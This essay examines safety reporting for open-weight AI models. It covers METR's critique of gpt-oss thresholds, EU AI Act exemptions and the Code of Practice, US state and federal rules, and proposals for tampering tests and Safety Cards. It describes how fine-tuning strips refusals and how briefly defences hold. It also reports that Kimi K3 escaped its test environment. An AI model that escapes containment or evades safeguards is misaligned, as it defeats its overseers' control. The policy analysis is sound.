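OpenAI defines "High" capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A test score alone can't show whether a model meets that definition, so someone has to decide beforehand which score would count.

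Whether a model is classed as "High" can depend on the rule for interpreting its test scores. In METR's account, o3 scored above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, all but ProtocolQA. It would have crossed the "High" threshold if the rule were to beat experts on most tests, but not if it had to beat them on every test. The choice of baseline can matter just as much. On the tacit-knowledge test, a score of 70% beats a strong individual expert but not the experts' combined answers.

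OpenAI published some of its criteria. It used the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold and said that ProtocolQA was a required part of the assessment. It did not say which combination of results would have led it to rate gpt-oss "High".

If a developer announces its rule for release only after seeing the test scores, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the rule to fit them. Even an honest developer might do this, because people who have spent months on a model can easily persuade themselves that the test it failed was the less important one. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next. Because new tests keep appearing, it suggests as a compromise that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

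A threshold based on comparison with other models needs care, because competitors' releases can raise it. Suppose developers release five open-weight models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the one before. No developer has made a large advance, but the fifth model scores 15 points higher than the model that preceded the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

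Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could check whether a released model exceeded a fixed threshold on a public test. If the test is private, like SecureBio's, the organisation that holds the questions could download the model and run the same check.

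## Does the law accept public weights in place of documentation?

METR could ask OpenAI for its release thresholds but could not make the company disclose them. A law can compel disclosure or excuse developers who make their models public, and the European Union's AI Act does some of each. Developers of certain open models may skip two kinds of documentation, but they still have other duties, and the exemption does not cover the most powerful models.

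### What the exemption removes

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if it generates language, or makes images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers use about that much computation to train a model with a billion weights.

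The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties for developers of these models.

| Duty | Who receives the result | Does it apply to a qualifying open model? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Write documentation for companies that build the model into their products | Those companies | No |
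| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | The Act does not require publication | Yes |
| Summarise the content used for training | The public | Yes |

Under Article 54, a qualifying developer based outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there.

The two documents that an open developer can skip are meant for regulators and business customers, and neither is a public safety report. Regulators receive the technical file only if they ask for it. For an ordinary model, then, the exemption mainly reduces what these two groups learn. The public would not have received the file from a closed developer either.

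### What a developer must publish to qualify

As well as publishing the weights, the developer must publish information about the model's architecture and how to use it, and release the model under a free and open-source licence.

The European Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. This is less detailed than the documentation the developer is excused from writing. The usage information need not include safety test results, and a developer could describe the model's limitations in a few general sentences.

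The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption if the licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. The licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular users.

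The developer also can't charge for the model. The European Commission's *Recital 103*, one of the paragraphs in which EU legislators explain the Act, excludes components from the exemption if a developer sells or otherwise monetises them, including through some uses of personal data. Under the guidelines, a developer may sell optional support or a premium version, but can't require customers to buy support to use the model.

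These conditions reward developers for letting other people build on a model and have little to do with whether outsiders can test it. Researchers can examine weights just as thoroughly under a non-commercial licence as under a free one, but only the free licence qualifies for the exemption. If the aim were to excuse developers whose models outsiders can check, the licence would only need to permit testing and publication of the results.

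### Are the reasons convincing?

*Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives two reasons for the exemption. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a model should be considered to have "high levels of transparency and openness" if its weights, architecture and usage information are public.

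The economic reason may justify sparing small developers some paperwork, but it is unrelated to whether anyone can learn the missing information another way. The transparency reason depends on outsiders being able to do so, and they can learn only some of it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical file covers the model's architecture, its training process, its training and test data, and the computing power and energy used. An open developer has to publish the architecture, and outsiders can run their own tests, but they cannot learn the training process or the developer's own test results from the weights.

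The European Commission's *Recital 104* recognises part of this problem. It keeps the training summary and copyright policy compulsory because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to the training methods and the developer's own test results, and the Act lets an open developer keep no documentation of either. inno3's *Open Source and AI* similarly criticises the Act's minimal definition of open source for guaranteeing neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model.

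A better defence of the exemption is that ordinary models pose less risk and regulators might never ask for most of the files. The missing documentation affects companies that build products on an open model more immediately than it affects regulators. It is meant to help these companies meet their own obligations under the Act, and includes where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. With an exempt model, they may have only the public training summary and whatever they can learn by testing.

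The Act also requires little of people who modify open models. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the documentation only has to cover the modification. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so someone who does it will almost never reach the threshold. For most modified versions, outside testing may be the only safety evidence available.

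### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a significant effect across the EU. The law presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk.

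A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

Recital 104 gives no detailed reason for the change. The legislators state only that transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the developer of such a model. A stronger argument is that outsiders with the weights can repeat some of the evaluations but can't fulfil the duties to reduce risks before release or investigate incidents inside the company. Evidence from before release also matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't take the model back.

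The threshold is harder to defend than the principle. Suppose two developers publish equally open models, one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other with 1.1 × 10²⁵. The first developer can skip the technical file unless the Commission designates its model. The second has to keep the file and assess systemic risk, even though outsiders can learn the same things from both sets of weights.

The group may also grow beyond the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that the rules would cover only about five to 15 developers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or let developers contest the presumption quickly. If it does neither, fewer open models will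 qualify for the exemption each year, whether or not they are close to the frontier.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show that its own methods are adequate. The Code treats outside testing differently before and after release.

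After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code lists publishing the weights as one way to provide this access, alongside a hosted service or supervised access on the developer's hardware.

Public weights may not meet every requirement. They usually include trained-in refusals, and the developer may have kept the version with the fewest safeguards private. Outsiders can remove the refusals, but the result may differ from the developer's version. The Code does not specify whether publishing only the ordinary version is enough. A developer could give the private version to a few vetted evaluators, since the Code allows the number of evaluators and the security measures to differ for each kind of access.

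The Code also protects evaluators who follow its rules from legal or technical retaliation. A developer's disclosure procedure normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Public weights can't help before release. Developers must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and that assessment must include testing by qualified independent evaluators. This testing isn't required if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

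Besides the model itself, the developer must give these evaluators its specification, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, along with enough time and computing power, as appropriate to the risk. An open-weight release leaves out most of this information.

The rule on reference models also shows that the drafters did not consider weights sufficient on their own. A developer may compare its model with another company's only if it has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment of that model, and the weights are only one item on the list of required information. With some exceptions for older models, the other model must also have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report on it.

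### The report that remains

A developer that follows the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

The report covers nearly everything that outsiders cannot get from the weights. The developer must describe how it trained and tested the model, which requests the model should refuse, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. It must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that explanation fail, and how it decided to go ahead. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs so that the regulator can check how the developer interpreted the scores.

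Publishing the weights ends one of these duties but can make others harder to meet. A developer must protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them, and not at all if a more capable model is already available to download. Safeguards must suit the way the developer distributes the model and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, which anyone can try on downloaded weights. The Code lists holding back the weights at first as an example of a safeguard.

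Developers must also keep watching for misuse after release, although they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The Code suggests collecting reports from users and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reads the Code as acknowledging this difficulty and encouraging open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model.

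The developer has to update the report if new evidence seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Outside testing could therefore lead to more reporting, for example by finding a dangerous ability that the developer missed.

Developers have to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. Someone who downloads the weights may therefore never learn why the developer thought it was safe to release them.

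### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, left the open-source exemption in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the package's proposed delay for high-risk AI systems did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

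The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these powers. The Commission can demand information, request access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and may use these powers if those are not enough.

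Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. For an open-weight model, the power to request information probably matters more than the power to request access, because the AI Office can download the released version like anyone else.

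*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The developer of an open-weight model could comply with a recall only in part, by no longer distributing the model.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It therefore has to rely heavily on what developers report and on tests that other people have done.

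### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

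SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model, with basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish a general framework for managing such risks. A model card or system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

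The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a download at least as well as a hosted service. Many open-weight developers may still have to file only the basic report, or none, because their models or revenues are too small. Those size limits don't depend on how easily outsiders can test the models. A small company that published a very large model could leave out the risk assessment even if nobody else had tested the model.

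The RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and makes no exception for open weights. New York's law differs more from California's in how quickly developers must report incidents, allowing 72 hours where California normally allows 15 days. Outside testing does not excuse a developer from reporting in either state.

### Government access before release in the United States

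The federal government instead gets early access to models without requiring developers to publish anything. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the system works like one in practice. The government had used export controls that month to make a developer withdraw two models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

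The framework apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, traces the exclusion to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. Supporters of open models stressed competition and the ease of adapting the models to specialised uses. These are reasons not to ban open models, but they are not evidence that outsiders would find the same dangers in time.

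MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing a model's weights should not exempt it from review. Open models can also behave dangerously in ordinary use. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's system.

Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so officials reviewing the model should not rely on its refusals. Review can still be useful, because officials could test the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and learn what a malicious user could do with it. MacCarthy defends review differently, arguing that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since the provider of a closed model can inspect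 fine-tuning data and close accounts.

Critics also doubt that the government could enforce a ban on a model that failed review. The reporter Tony Peng points out that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would mostly stop law-abiding American users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights through large platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, both of which US law can reach. A ban could therefore reduce, but not eliminate, use of a dangerous model. For models from abroad, he suggests making review a condition of access to the US market and seeking cooperation with China.

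Peng's objection is much weaker against a review before release, when the developer can still withhold the weights. By leaving out open-weight models, the government gives up that review and has to rely on tests after release, such as CAISI's.

| Rule | What openness excuses | What it does not excuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | Technical file for regulators, documentation for business customers, EU representative | Copyright policy, training summary |
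| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Nothing | Documentation, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Separate access to the released version for outside evaluators; protecting weights from theft once they are public | Outside evaluation before release, Model Report |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Transparency report, safety framework and incident reports, depending on the developer's size |
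| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nothing | Safety framework, incident reports |
| US framework for access before release | Apparently, the whole review | Other federal powers, such as export controls |

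## What do open-weight developers report now, and what are they asked to report?

Many open-weight developers fall outside the laws on safety reporting or below their size limits, so they largely decide for themselves what to publish. Most publish little about the dangers specific to public weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the US research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluation of 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that most existing tests suit hosted models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to cover those risks, including four labelled PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none, although their developers may still have run the usual tests for hosted models.

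### What developers write about safeguards

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that year. They then read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model, looking for specific safeguards.

They looked for five safeguards that don't depend on the developer keeping control of the model: choosing training data for safety, training the model so that its protections are hard to remove, testing how well it resists tampering, releasing it in stages, and making copies traceable. Tampering means changing the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it.

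| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tests against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
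| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA 8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models, most of them known for their use in deepfakes. Two had a few sentences on choosing training data, and the other four had nothing on any of the five safeguards. Across all 16 models, 71 of the 80 entries are "no mention".

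The researchers recorded how much developers wrote about each safeguard, not whether it worked, and they caution that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. They left out the separate filtering models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia offer alongside their main models, because anyone running the weights can switch those filters off. Some of the entries on training data give developers too much credit, because the developer described safety training at a later stage rather than filtering of the original data, and the effects of filtering seem to last longer.

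Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the blanks: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without saying so, or no effective methods exist yet. A developer that has already run a tampering test could easily publish the result, but one that hasn't would have to run the test first. Readers can't tell from a blank whether the developer ran a test, but they could if the developer wrote "we did not test this".

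Paskov and colleagues' results suggest that reporting was still sparse in April 2026. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they are not fully independent. Z.ai has since used staged release, one of the missing safeguards, for GLM-5.3.

### Open and closed developers compared

Closed developers often disclose little too. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about subjects such as their main models' training data, risk reduction and economic impact. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies averaged 40. The average was 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the scoring criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

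Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall and in every major area. IBM and AI21 Labs account for this lead, since the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were all in the bottom half. IBM came first, and the companies fell into three clusters with average scores of about 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025).

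Submitting its own report may raise a company's score, because the company can use the report to disclose new information. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta among the seven companies that did so, while the researchers compiled the reports on Alibaba and DeepSeek. Meta's score still fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

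A high score doesn't show that a company has tested for the dangers of open weights. The researchers judged IBM on Granite 3.3, and Casper and colleagues found nothing about tampering in that model's documentation. They judged OpenAI on its closed model o3, so OpenAI did not count as an open developer in this comparison, despite its unusually detailed work on gpt-oss.

Open and closed developers alike report poorly on their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

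### Does openness cause thin reporting?

IBM came first in the index and Meta was in the bottom half, though both publish weights, so openness can't explain most of the difference between them. In a regression, Reuel and colleagues also found no clear effect of openness on how detailed the reporting was for most of the topics they studied.

Openness could still be part of the reason some developers report less. A developer that only publishes weights has no filters, monitoring or account bans of its own to describe, so its report may be shorter for a harmless reason. It may also consider users responsible for what they do with the model, or expect outsiders to find the problems. None of these studies measured how often developers think this way.

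A developer's staff size probably affects how much it reports. LLaDA 8B came from a university group, which would have struggled to run a biosecurity study like OpenAI's. But Alibaba and Meta have enough staff for such a study, so a lack of staff doesn't explain their low scores.

Legal duties would explain little of the difference between companies' reports in 2025, because most of the ten language models came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and before California's reporting law took effect. Those laws could lead to fuller reports from the largest developers.

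Casper and colleagues note that private developers have little reason to invest in robust safeguards for open-weight models, because the research is risky and any safeguard will withstand only limited tampering. Publishing a tampering test can also put a developer at a commercial disadvantage, because it shows customers and regulators how dangerous the model can become, while a competitor that skips the test avoids the bad publicity. An opinion piece in Transformer observes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

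Stanford HAI concludes that transparency currently depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. This fits the wide spread of scores, but doesn't explain why IBM prioritises transparency more than Meta does.

### Why open weights need different tests

The developer of a hosted model can test the system its customers will use, with the filters and monitoring switched on, but an open-weight developer has to consider every version that other people might make from the model. Tse and colleagues therefore say developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.

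Testing with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper limit. That claim is too strong, because a better attack might succeed where the simulated one failed, but the result should still be closer to the worst case than the result from prompts alone.

An attacker can tamper with a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights, merging it with another model, compressing it, or editing its internal signals as it runs. Casper and colleagues report that most research on removing safeguards covers only fine-tuning, and that a defence can withstand one kind of tampering but fail against another.

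Researchers who develop defences against hostile fine-tuning often report that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack these defences, even the best last only several hundred training steps. One step can use many examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason to let outsiders check a developer's claims about its safeguards. Even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

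A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also get it from outside sources. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model without knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. A developer that filters its training data therefore needs to test the model with documents and search tools, which attackers will have.

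Some of the risk comes from people who mean no harm. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records therefore can't assume that the developer's safety results still hold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues more generally that a modified model may fail tests that the original passed, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests it before use.

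The danger can also extend to other companies' products. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers watch for attacks. Testing only the open-weight model's own behavior does not measure this risk.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed proposal written specifically for open-weight developers is the voluntary framework that Tse and colleagues produced for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026. It applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models available.

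Before building a model, the developer should estimate its "safety gap", the difference between its dangerous abilities with safeguards intact and with them removed. This gap tends to grow with model size. Before release, the developer should simulate tampering, give auditors full access to the weights and internal signals, and compare the model with existing models and tools to see how much risk it adds. If the developer later materially changes the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release, it should retest whatever the change affects.

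To decide how much risk is acceptable, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope with the harm. The framework describes four levels of potential attacker:

- ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams that can retrain the whole model
- groups with resources comparable to the developer's own

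A professional team can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A level of ability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous in an open-weight one.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish the weights of a green-zone model with normal documentation. It must restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. It suspends the release of a red-zone model.

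Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four considerations and give no scores that would move a model from one zone to another. Two developers could therefore follow the framework, get identical test results and make opposite decisions, and outsiders would have no clear rule for checking either decision. METR had the same concern about OpenAI's process for gpt-oss.

The framework recommends publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights. In the card, developers should state whether the model reasons at length before answering, whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. A developer can describe such monitoring on its own service, but a downloaded copy may run without any monitoring, so the developer would need to specify in the card whether the description applies to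 its service or to downloaded copies.

The framework does not specify whether the published evaluation data should include tampering test results, or whether the developer should explain its choice of zone. A developer could therefore follow it and still publish much less about the worst case than OpenAI did.

Tse and colleagues expect outsiders to look for bugs, biases and false claims by the developer, and to attack the model with the same public tools criminals would use. They caution that this benefit "is not automatic" and depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. In their view, outsiders need the developer's documents as context for this work.

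Z.ai helped write these recommendations, and the framework presents Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example. But Z.ai's model card didn't include the results of its safety evaluations, so outsiders can't judge whether the results justified the release.

The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is reasonable for comparing open and hosted releases, but a company that runs a downloaded model as an agent still needs to know whether the model cheats or deceives people.

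### Who would supply what

Chae and colleagues propose the Safety Card, a standard form on which developers would report what they did not test as well as what they did. It has entries for specific known failures, untested languages, and limits on the time and resources available for evaluation. Developers that trained their model on text generated by a closed model can use the card to warn that the text may carry hidden biases from that model.

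Safety Cards would apply only to the exact version tested. Anyone who fine-tuned or redistributed the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations, but many people who modify models are hobbyists who would probably ignore this requirement. Hosting platforms could require a card before listing a model, though Tse and colleagues note that people who upload modified versions do not reliably keep even the original restrictions on use.

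The proposals together divide the work as follows.

| Item | Developer's part | Outsiders' part | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | How much it removed, and the computing used | None | Casper and colleagues |
| Tampering | Simulated attacks before release | Full-access audits before release, and further attacks afterwards | Tse and colleagues |
| Failures and gaps in testing | A specific list of both | Faults the developer missed, and mismatches with its claims | Chae and colleagues for the list, Tse and colleagues for the checks |
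| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | What the monitoring covers, and the remaining risk | None | Tse and colleagues |
| Decision to release | Comparison with existing models, and a risk zone | None | Tse and colleagues |
| Modified versions | Estimate of how dangerous they could become | New tests by whoever publishes the version | Tse and colleagues for the estimate, Chae and colleagues for the tests |
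| Misuse after release | Signs of abuse on its own hosted services, and shared warnings | Monitoring by hosting platforms, and shared warnings | Tse and colleagues |

None of these proposals excuses a developer from reporting something just because outsiders could test for it. Tse and colleagues come closest, suggesting that threats found by the community might allow higher capability thresholds over time. Higher thresholds would let developers release more capable models, but would not remove anything from their reports.

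Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test safeguards in good faith, and that some create legal or technical obstacles to this testing. A developer that wants to rely on outside scrutiny should at least publicly permit it.

### The burden on small developers

The main objection to these proposals is that small developers have less money for safety testing. A company that sells access to a hosted model can recover the cost from customers, but a developer who gives the weights away may earn nothing from downloads. If reporting costs too much, the developer might keep the weights private or abandon the model, and researchers would lose the chance to test it.

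Another argument concerns international competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the default source of open-weight models worldwide and calls for a "safe harbor" for open weights. A safe harbour usually protects companies that meet stated conditions, so a government could make a basic safety report one of those conditions.

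The objection is stronger against some duties than others. A developer already knows how it filtered its data and which tests it skipped, so reporting this takes little work. Testing a model with its refusals removed is fairly cheap, but few small developers could afford a full study of malicious fine-tuning in biology. Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, address this problem by weighing what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it places on the developer.

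Another reply is to require more of developers as their models become more capable. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring only when an open-weight model surpasses the best closed ones. Models that match the best closed ones would follow standard tests and shared safety guidance. Models well below that level would need only simplified evaluation and oversight by the community and industry. Transformer also published a call for stricter conditions on more advanced models, perhaps including letting only verified users download the weights.

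This would spare most small developers, but a small company that built a very capable model would still face the heaviest duties, and it should, because an attacker who downloads the model gains the same abilities whatever the developer's size. Governments could help such a company by paying for specialist tests, which would cost less than having every user repeat them.

Tying duties to the current frontier can also mean lighter duties for an equally dangerous model. Suppose an open-weight model matches the best closed model this year, and another developer publishes an equally capable one next year, when closed models have moved well ahead. The second developer would face lighter duties. That makes sense if people can already misuse the same abilities elsewhere, but a stronger closed model with working safeguards doesn't give criminals the same help. A fixed threshold for the most dangerous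 abilities would avoid this problem. The framework's red lines could serve as that threshold if developers published the test scores at which a model crosses them.

There is little evidence on whether reporting discourages open release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests and then published it, and IBM publishes its weights while disclosing more than any other company in the Stanford index. Both are large companies, so their experience doesn't show what a ten-person laboratory would do. A laboratory of that size with an ordinary model would probably have the resources to publish a short card listing the tests it ran and the ones it skipped, and readers would learn more from that card than from most of the documents that Casper and colleagues examined.
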